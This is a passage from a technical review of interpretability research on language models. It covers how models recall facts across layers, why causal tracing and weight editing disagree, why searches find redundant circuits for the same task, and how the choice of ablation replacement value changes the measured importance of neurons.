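A mismatch can appear even without any change to the weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) compares patching with steering, which adds an averaged difference between two sets of activations to the model's activity. Steering worked well at early layers where patching had almost no effect. The difference between affecting one run and affecting every run therefore explains only part of the mismatch, because the kind of activity inserted also matters.

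### Lock and isolate

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the whole set of layers that a model needs to recall a fact. They call this set a path. In their example, the model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

The first step is to find the layer by which the model has processed the name's tokens enough to answer. An operation called lock copies the state of those tokens after a given layer into all later layers at the same tokens. Other tokens can still read the name's state, but later layers can no longer develop it. If the lock comes too early, the model produces a generic continuation such as "The". In the example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the state can be locked and the model still answers "German".

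They then work out which of the layers up to layer 9 the name has to pass through. This requires a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model answers "English". An operation called isolate sends Merkel's name through a chosen list of layers:

1. The first layer on the list receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel".
2. Each later layer on the list receives the output of the previous layer on the list.
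3. The layers in between receive the activity from the Bill Gates run.

The skipped layers contain activity about Gates, so other tokens cannot get the answer "German" from them. The search starts at the embedding and looks for the longest jump that preserves this answer. That jump is to layer 4, because jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English". From the output of layer 4, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches layer 9 or until locking the latest output is enough to produce "German".

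Hochman and colleagues applied this procedure to 2,000 prompts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). On average, the name's state became sufficient at layer 4.61 in LLaMA and layer 7.97 in Qwen. Most paths contained several layers, so usually no single layer retrieved the fact. Skipping was much more common in Qwen, where 78.6% of the paths left out at least one layer before the answer became available, than in LLaMA, where 33.1% did.

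### Deeper alternative paths

The first search, which finds the primary path, has to end by the layer that lock identified. When Hochman and colleagues removed this limit, they found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer, ended much deeper in the network and made larger jumps. A path counts as an alternative if it differs at all from the primary path, so it may share some layers with it.

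The researchers ran two further tests on the name's state at the end of each path. In the knockout test, they ran the model along the path to its end, then replaced the name's state in all later layers with the state from the Gates run. In the injection test, they copied the path's final state into all later layers but filled all earlier layers with activity from the Gates run.

| | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
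|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Mean number of steps, including the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Wrong answer after knockout | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Wrong answer after injection | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |

The knockout results show that the model still reads the name's state after the path has ended, but the injection results show that the final state alone is often not enough. Lock does not rely on the final state alone, because it leaves Merkel's activity in the earlier layers, where other tokens can read it. Injection replaces that activity with activity about Gates. The name's tokens in the later layers are therefore not a complete cut, because some information has already moved to other tokens. In a separate test on LLaMA, 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternative paths included at least one layer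 that had to pass information about the name directly to later tokens.

Hochman and colleagues also joined the early part of a primary path to the late part of the alternative path for the same prompt. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, which means many facts have more than two paths. The search probably misses others, because it always takes the longest available jump.

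### Necessary stages and the editing mismatch

Hochman and colleagues suggest that these results could explain why tracing and editing disagree. If recalling a fact takes several steps, an edit could succeed by interfering with any necessary step, even if the model does not store the fact there. But they did not edit any weights, so we have to compare their suggestion with editing experiments on other models.

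Edits appear to work even at layers that are not on the path, which should not happen if they work only at necessary steps. In GPT-J, ROME scored above 96% on average at each of layers 17, 21 and 25. The primary paths in LLaMA and Qwen end, on average, in the first quarter of the network, and if GPT-J is similar, these layers are far beyond the end of most of its paths. Edits in Dream also succeeded well beyond the region that tracing identified.

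The knockout results suggest a broader explanation. Other tokens keep reading the subject's state after the path has ended, so an edit only has to change that state before they finish reading it. The edited layer does not have to be necessary in an ordinary run, just as layer 8 did nothing in the Space Needle example. This would also explain why the last layer was the exception in GPT-J, since no attention follows it to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

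If necessary steps still affect which layer is best, we might expect the best layer to vary from fact to fact, since different facts have different paths. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that this variation made little difference to whether edits succeeded. On one benchmark with LLaMA2-7B, accuracy was 0.967 when every fact was edited at the same well-chosen layer and 0.969 when each fact was edited at its own best layer. The fixed layer could do this well because it lies on nearly every fact's path, which would fit Hochman and colleagues' explanation, but three layers chosen at random averaged 0.958 in the same model, which is hard to explain unless edits work almost anywhere. The choice of layer mattered more in GPT-2 XL, where random layers averaged 0.854 and a layer chosen using gradients reached 0.985.

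Facts vary more under a stricter standard. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) used ROME to edit facts in English in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and measured how far each edit was from the change the same fact needed in other languages. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24 across 82 facts. But choosing the best layer for each fact reduced the average mismatch only from 0.895 to 0.801.

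Hochman and colleagues' explanation therefore fits edits at early layers better than at late ones. To test it directly, researchers could first find the path for each fact, then edit layers on and off that path, using the same method for both.

### Layers the model uses and layers that could do the job

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative paths in an ordinary run, even though they work under intervention. The paths could be remnants of training.

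If the model still answers "German" when the lock operation freezes the state of "Angela Merkel" after layer 9, then an ordinary run doesn't need later layers to process those tokens. The later layers might still compute the answer a second time, or compute it only when the early layers fail, as backup heads do in the IOI task.

The alternative paths also depend on inputs that would never occur in an ordinary run, such as the embedding of a name passed straight to a middle layer. Whether that layer then works normally depends on how interchangeable the layers are, and the evidence on this is mixed. Meng and colleagues cite research in which changing the order of layers had little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite research in which swapping layers arbitrarily did great damage.

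The depth at which the alternative paths end depends on the activity that fills the skipped layers. Hochman and colleagues repeated the search, filling those layers with the name's most recent state on the path instead of counterfactual noise from the Gates run. The alternative paths then ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at layer 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. They suggest that activity about Gates pushes the model towards "English", so the model has to establish "German" earlier to override it. The number of steps hardly changed, from 9.47 to 8.99 in LLaMA and from 10.47 to 10.69 in Qwen. The finding that recall takes several steps is therefore more reliable than any claim about where an alternative path ends.

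A successful edit or alternative path establishes only that a site could do the job, meaning that some activity we put there would produce the answer. It does not establish that the model uses the site, meaning that activity there contributes to the answer in an ordinary run. Hase and colleagues propose the same distinction as a hypothesis about storage: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

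This distinction matters for how well an edit lasts. Benz and colleagues compared how GPT-2 XL reaches original and edited answers by converting its state after each layer into a prediction. For "Elon Musk was born in", "South" became the top prediction at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", the new answer was already the top prediction at layer 24. The edited model gave the intended answer, but did not reach it the way it had recalled the original fact.

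*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) presents evidence that ROME and a related method leave the original facts in place and override them through excessive attention. A single mask that suppresses this attention restored the original answer for over 80% of the edits it was trained on and 70% of other edits.

Edits can be more durable when researchers choose sites for their role in recall. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which sport the models associated with particular athletes. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport, then fine-tuned only the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For comparison, they fine-tuned components selected by causal tracing. They then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits to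 the causally traced components, but only about 20% after edits to the layers chosen with probes. Edits to the probe-selected layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. This advantage nearly disappeared when they changed the answer for every athlete in a sport, and most choices of site performed about equally well.

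## Nearly disjoint circuits for the same language task

To find a circuit, researchers usually remove parts of a model and check whether it still gives the right answer. This is unreliable if other parts compensate for the removed ones, because a part that normally contributes a lot can then seem unimportant. Researchers first noticed this with single attention heads. More recently, they have found whole circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task with almost no connections in common, and they disagree about whether such circuits are different mechanisms.

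### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found two "negative name movers" in GPT-2's IOI circuit, in addition to the name mover heads and the backup heads that replace them after an ablation. The negative name movers write the opposite of the names they attend to, which makes the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

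In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the same kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute.

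The total effect should be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. McGrath and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which the output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where u is the input and x = u in an ordinary run. Suppose f is 0 as long as x = u, and u otherwise. In an ordinary run x supplies the whole output. If we set x to 0, f supplies it instead and y doesn't change, so the total effect of x is zero.

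Repair in the real model was partial. After a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 10 units would lower the logit by about 3. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer and lowered it less after the ablation.

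Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

### A search that avoids known connections

Backup heads substitute for particular parts of a circuit, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for complete alternative circuits. It treats GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,500 connections between components, and tests a circuit by running the model with every connection outside the circuit set to zero.

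The search gives each connection *e* an adjustable number l_e, which a function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the search favours keeping the connection. Gradient descent changes these numbers but leaves the model's weights alone. It minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

L_fidelity is low when the circuit gives the right answers, and L_complete is low when the model fails without the circuit. The other two terms are

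L_sparsity = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over all connections, and  
L_overlap = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over connections in circuits already found,

where |E| is the total number of connections. Keeping a new connection therefore costs λ_s/|E|, and keeping one from an earlier circuit costs (λ_s + λ_o)/|E|. The search will reuse an old connection only if it improves the other terms by enough to cover the higher price.

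On the IOI task, this produced two circuits that always gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names would give 50%. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the search eliminated nearly all of the overlap beyond chance. Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. For a set of grammar tasks and a code-completion task, the penalised search found pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11%.

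The circuits are much more alike if we compare components instead of connections. Each uses roughly 70% of the model's components, and these sets of components overlap by 64%. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how information travels between components.

### Twenty circuits and three connections

The researchers then ran the search 20 times for the IOI task. On average, the circuits had 929 connections and an accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits.

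The 11 shared connections look like a very small core with about 900 largely replaceable connections around it. They had an accuracy of over 90% on their own, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all 20. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead treats the small intersection as evidence against a common core.

The researchers searched within the 11 and found a circuit with three connections that was still right 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to attention head 10.7 (in layer 10), and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found.

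In the intact model, this head attends mostly to the right name and lowers its score. It can still produce the right answer in the three-connection circuit, probably because the circuit supplies the information that the head copies but no information about which tokens to attend to. If the head therefore attends to all tokens equally, it lowers the score of every name. The repeated name appears twice, so its score falls further, and the other name ends up with the higher score. If this explanation is right, the circuit performs the task by a method that the model does not use.

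Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The connections can therefore matter a great deal together even though each is dispensable on its own, like the two inputs to an OR gate. This is puzzling because the connections form a chain, and removing one already breaks it. The second removal must therefore reduce accuracy through some other route that uses these connections.

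When the researchers prohibited all three, the search could no longer find an IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only when they split the sentences into two groups, those in which the right name comes first, such as "Anna and Ben went out; Ben gave a drink to", and those in which it comes second. The researchers conclude that the core is essential only to the combined task. However, the separate tasks are easier, because a circuit can always choose the first name, or always the second, without checking which name occurs twice. The circuits that avoid the core may therefore not identify indirect objects.

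The core also makes the completeness test less informative. All 20 circuits contain its three connections, and removing only those three from the full model lowers accuracy to 31.2%. A circuit that contains them could therefore pass the test whatever its other 900 connections do.

### Finding a mechanism or building one

An optimiser that can keep or delete 32,500 connections might assemble a new mechanism from the model's parts, and the three-connection circuit is probably an example. Setting over 96% of the connections to zero also puts the remaining components in conditions that never occur in an ordinary run.

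*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active in normal operation. The circuits' accuracy in isolation cannot establish this, because a backup head would also become active when the search cuts off the main heads. Measuring direct effects in the intact model, as McGrath and colleagues did, would be more convincing.

Much of the variety among circuits depends on how strict the test is. When a different search method, Edge Pruning, rewarded only the right answer, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the minimum overlap was 34%.

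It would be more useful to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, or to train the mask on scrambled answers, than to compare a circuit with random sets of connections, which nobody has optimised. If the search still produced circuits that were accurate on new sentences, high accuracy would be weak evidence that it had found something the model learned.

### The argument from superposition

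*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then have to share directions, so different groups of connections may add up to nearly the same output.

The proof approximates each connection's effect as a fixed list of numbers, its contribution to the output on each test prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its connections' lists. The proof divides the space of possible sums into small cells. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and have nearly the same effect. If a cell contains enough circuits, some pair of them must also have few connections in common. Small differences in effect don't change the model's top answer as long as each answer's score shifts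 by less than half the gap between the top two.

The paper's assumptions, which it calls mild, are quite demanding here. Adding up separate effects is a good approximation for small changes to a network, but deleting 96% of its connections is a large change. Two circuits in the same cell also agree with each other but not necessarily with the full model, so the proof has to assume separately that they agree with the full model.

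The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph, which for GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections and therefore 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Even if each prompt contributed only one number, with only two possible ranges, 157 prompts would create 2¹⁵⁷ cells, more than the number of circuits. The argument shows how multiple circuits could arise, but it does not guarantee them for a realistic set of prompts.

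### Interchangeable copying circuits

Makou and colleagues interpret the variety of circuits differently. Their 75 circuits from five Pythia models come from a copying task. Each prompt listed five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and the model had to predict the target. They drew words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four, and extracted three circuits from each model for each of these five word sets.

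The search method, ACDC, considers one connection at a time. It replaces the activity on that connection with activity from a prompt without the repetition, and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. At an OR gate, which connection it keeps therefore depends on the order in which it considers them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that order matters in GPT-2 too. Across runs that differed only in the order in which ACDC considered the heads within each layer, 608 connections appeared in at least one IOI circuit, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

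In the largest Pythia model, two circuits for the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits for different bands overlapped by 36.6%. Word frequency therefore had a real but very small effect on which connections ACDC kept.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those that appeared in only one. If the added connections performed a computation specific to, say, rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. But the average improvement in the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as in the condition where ACDC had found them.

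The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core, which recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Makou and colleagues therefore describe the circuits as many versions of one mechanism.

The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for common words had an accuracy of 71.7% on rare words, while circuits for rare words had an accuracy of 92.1% on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and this difference in accuracy reversed in four of the five models.

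They also swapped the final position's state between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than the transfer results because in three of the five models, the best layer for the swap was the last one, where the final position is a complete cut. A swap there should succeed even if the earlier layers processed common and rare words completely differently.

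### Counting connections or components

The apparent accuracy of a circuit also depends on which connections researchers leave intact when they test it. Suppose ACDC keeps one of an attention head's 50 outgoing connections. In an edge-level evaluation, only that connection carries the head's normal activity, while in a source-level evaluation all 50 do, because the head belongs to the circuit.

Makou and colleagues compared the two evaluations using only the connections common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this strict core had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The source-level test restored connections outside the core, which made an inadequate set of connections look almost perfect.

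Source-level evaluation can hide differences between circuits, which matters for claims of uniqueness. Circuits A and B in GPT-2 each include about 70% of the model's components, so a source-level test of either one would restore a large part of the model, including many of the connections on which the two circuits differ.

### A task with two known mechanisms

As a positive control, Makou and colleagues used the small transformers mentioned earlier, which had to follow either a copying rule or a recall rule depending on a cue. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the MLPs in those layers damaged recall but not copying. This established, before the circuit search began, that the two rules depended on different components.

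Makou and colleagues then ran ACDC on the six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, on average (−6% of the improvement on their own rule).

The control shows that the tests can detect two clearly separated mechanisms. It is less informative about mechanisms that share most of their components or always give the same answer. The copying and recall rules give different answers to prompts that are identical apart from the cue, so a circuit for one rule fails on the other. Circuits A and B solve the same IOI sentences, so a transfer test on those sentences could not separate them.

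### Several mechanisms or several descriptions

The two papers' results are more compatible than their titles suggest. In both, repeated searches find accurate circuits with different connections, while a shared core accounts for most of the performance. Makou and colleagues consider three explanations for these differences: the search may be unstable, one computation may have several minimal descriptions, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They have evidence for the first two and say that testing for the third would require ablating several circuits.

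For GPT-2, researchers could keep the 96 connections that A and B share and remove the other 1,062 in A, the other 1,193 in B, or both sets. If A and B are independent pathways, the model should still perform the task when one set is removed but fail when both are. It should also still perform the task when A's set is removed along with 1,193 connections that belong to neither circuit. If A and B are two descriptions of one mechanism, removing A's set should not make B's especially important.

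A backup pathway could produce the same pattern as an independent one. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to measure what A and B contribute when nothing has been removed.

The existing results make it unlikely that A and B are completely independent. Removing all of A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, but the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either B depends on the connections it shares with A, or other parts of the damaged model interfere with B.

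Another approach is to look for sentences where different mechanisms should make different mistakes. In "Anna and Ben went out. Anna was hot and Anna was thirsty, so Ben gave a drink to", Anna appears three times and Ben twice. A circuit that chooses the name with fewer mentions would answer "Ben", while one that tracks who is giving the drink would answer "Anna". If A and B gave the same wrong answers to many such sentences, that would be evidence for a single mechanism, while consistently different mistakes would be evidence for two.

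Makou and colleagues have some evidence of this kind for copying. In the four larger Pythia models, the two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. This rate was no higher for circuits for the same frequency band than for circuits for different bands. However, all the examples had the same format, so they might not reveal two different ways of copying.

### Components that matter for every task

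A shared core could also consist of general components that the model needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with five language models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

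Ablating these circuits usually reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of attention heads and MLPs, so the damage did not come simply from making the model smaller. But on average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method of estimating importance, the difference was 5.4 points.

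In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were entire MLPs, and one was an attention head that attended mostly to the start of the text regardless of the task.

The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, so low overlap can reflect the choice of method. High overlap does not show that two tasks use the same algorithm, since the first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average.

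The core that Makou and colleagues found probably includes some machinery specific to copying. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the word to be copied were in the strict core. Other parts of the core may be needed for many tasks. Ablating the core and testing the model on other tasks would help distinguish the general parts from those specific to copying.

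Li and Subramani found circuits that were much more specific to each task when they selected individual MLP neurons instead of whole components. Ablating a task's own circuit then reduced performance on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit. But these circuits varied greatly from one example to the next. On a typical task, only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an example were also selected for at least half of the other examples, compared with 88.6% for components. For IOI, even the recurring neurons seemed unnecessary, since ablating them didn't change the model's accuracy.

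## Neuron groups whose importance depends on the replacement value

Li and Subramani ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with average values. But some neurons matter a great deal under one replacement value and hardly at all under another. Choosing where to intervene is therefore not enough to determine what would have happened if a variable had been different, because the result can also depend on the replacement value.

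### What each replacement value tests

Suppose a neuron's activation on an input is μ + d, where μ is its average over a reference set of inputs and d is how far this input departs from that average. Suppose also that the output changes by w for each unit of activation. The common replacements then have these effects:

| Replacement | Value written | Change in output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
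| Zero ablation | 0 | −w(μ + d) | Does the output depend on the neuron being active at all? |
| Mean ablation | μ | −wd | Does it depend on how this input differs from the average? |
| Resampling | μ + d′, from an unrelated input | w(d′ − d) | Does it depend on anything that varies between inputs? |
| Patching from a chosen source | μ + dₛ | w(dₛ − d) | Does it depend on what differs between these two inputs? |

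*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the same split into an average and a variation to explain why zero and mean ablation rank attention heads differently.

If a neuron's activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and w is its weight on the output, the mean squared change in output is w²(μ² + σ²) for zero ablation, w²σ² for mean ablation and 2w²σ² for resampling from a random input. Zero ablation therefore has a much larger effect than the other two on a neuron with a high, steady activation, while resampling has the largest effect on a neuron whose activations average zero.

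Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when μ is close to zero, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern. It ablated the units most involved in grammatical agreement with both methods and compared the losses in accuracy. In five models with average activations near zero, the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

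The choice of replacement value can also matter little when a component contributes a lot. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing such components with three different replacement values changed the same predictions to within seven percentage points. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ablating the neurons for one domain hurt performance in that domain most, with each of the three methods it used.

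In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose replacing the value at a site with the constant that leaves the model performing best. They attribute any further damage from other values to "spoofing", in which the inserted value gives the rest of the model misleading information. Their method measures how well the model can perform without the information at a site, so it gives the lowest estimate of the site's importance.

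### Twelve neurons with nearly constant activations

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz studied how the small language model Qwen3-0.6B answers ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. For each question, he selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers, half by the measured effect of zeroing them and half by an estimate based on gradients. He intervened on them only at the last token of the prompt.

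Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The effects of the individual neurons added up to almost exactly the effect of the group, and the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. Zeroing the group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

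However, replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by 1% at most. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 but usually differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zeroing therefore changed a typical activation about 20 times as much as switching questions does. If the margin responds in proportion, a change of 0.12 should shift it by about 1%, which fits the result.

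These neurons cannot indicate which letter to choose, because their values hardly depend on the question. Inserting values from a question whose correct answer was the other letter also made almost no difference. A constant signal could still help, perhaps by strengthening an answer that other parts of the model have computed. The zeroing result shows that the model relies on this signal, but the resampling result shows that it is much the same for every capital. We don't know from these results how the neurons behave on other kinds of prompt, where their values might vary more.

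*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had found a more extreme case. A few activations in language models are enormous and nearly constant. Setting them to zero severely damaged the models, but setting them to their averages did not, so the paper describes them as acting like biases, which are fixed numbers a network adds regardless of its input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale for comparing replacement values. They take a pair of inputs with opposite answers and call the neuron's activations a on the first and a′ on the second. Writing the value v on the first input then amounts to a dose

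λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. If a neuron's activations on the two inputs are 3 and 1, zeroing the 3 is a dose of −2. If they are 2.6 and 2.4, as they might be for one of Yavuz's neurons, zeroing the 2.6 is a dose of −25, far beyond what either input produces. With zero ablation, the researcher does not choose the dose, and it can differ for every pair of inputs.

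### A component for which swapping does more damage

The opposite pattern also occurs. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared swapping and zeroing the same component at the last token of a prompt. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP with its output from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place.

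Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, swapping this MLP's output caused 2.31 times as much squared change as zeroing it. The MLP ranked first among 24 components by the swap-based measure but ninth by zero ablation. Swapping did much less damage when both prompts asked about the same relation, such as citizenship, while sharing a subject reduced the damage less. The MLP therefore seems to carry information mainly about what kind of fact the prompt asks for, and replacing that information with the wrong information does more damage than removing it.

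The ratio of 2.31 is also too large for the simple formulas above. With a random source, they allow a ratio of at most 2, because 2σ² cannot exceed twice μ² + σ². Later layers therefore cannot be responding to this MLP in the same fixed proportion on every prompt. When Guo, Du and Chen held the later layers at their original values, the effect of the swap fell by 82%, which confirms that most of it passes through those layers.

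### From "Scar" to "Simba"

Yavuz's second study follows up an essay by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. Goodfire does not report which intervention it used to remove the neurons.

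Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, for example "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model first has to identify Simba, called the bridge, and then Scar. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered about half of the questions correctly, although they could nearly always answer each step on its own. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions that the model answered correctly and for which the correct answer scored far enough above the bridge.

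For each question, he chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a prompt that asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then ranked the bridge above the right answer in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Unlike the neurons in the first study, these were sensitive to content. Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, moving the model both towards "Simba" and away from "Scar". But activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by about 85% to 92%, roughly half as much as activations from the matching first step. Some of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

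### Testing every subset

To find out how many neurons the shift required, Yavuz patched every subset of each group. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. A subset is sufficient if patching it lowers the margin below zero, so that the model prefers the bridge. A sufficient subset is minimal if no smaller subset within it is sufficient.

For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. Yavuz found two minimal subsets with no neuron in common for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the preference in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

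The summed effects of the single neurons, scaled down by about a fifth, predicted the effects of these disjoint subsets well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90). The neurons therefore behave mostly like terms in a sum, and a subset is sufficient if its terms add up to more than the margin. So the subsets are probably not rival mechanisms like the two explanations of the XOR network.

The number of disjoint sufficient subsets then depends on the margin. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons are sufficient, so the group contains four disjoint sufficient subsets. If the margin is 6.5, a sufficient subset needs seven neurons, and any two such subsets must share at least two. The neurons look redundant only in the first case, even though they do the same thing in both.

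The data fit this account. Disjoint sufficient subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions when the original margin was below 4, and for 4 of 13 when it was 4 or more. Yavuz calls this link with the model's confidence exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen. The margins also varied with the model and the question, so either could explain the difference.

The counts also cover only subsets of 12 selected neurons, and the selection favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could have missed neurons that work only in combination. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin without checking what the model wrote. He did check four sufficient subsets of four neurons each for the *Lion King* question in Qwen. All four made the model write "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons, so no two of these subsets were disjoint.

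### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even in a very simple model. Several components, called carriers, each add a number to a score. The model gives one answer if the score is positive and another if it is negative. If carrier i contributes cᵢ, then

- patching it changes the score by cᵢ(source) − cᵢ(base), the contrast between the two inputs
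- ablating it changes the score by −cᵢ(base), which depends only on its level on the base input.

Neither quantity limits the other. In one of Khemais's examples, each carrier contributes −½ on the base input and 1 on the source input. With two carriers and nothing else in the sum, the scores are:

| | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | −½ | −½ | −1 | negative |
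| Source input | 1 | 1 | 2 | positive |
| Base, carrier 1 patched | 1 | −½ | ½ | positive |
| Base, carrier 1 ablated | 0 | −½ | −½ | negative |

Patching either carrier changes the answer, but ablating either one does not. A researcher who only patched would therefore conclude that each carrier controls the answer, while one who only ablated would think neither matters. Neither carrier compensates for the loss of the other here, so an ablation can have a weak effect without self-repair.

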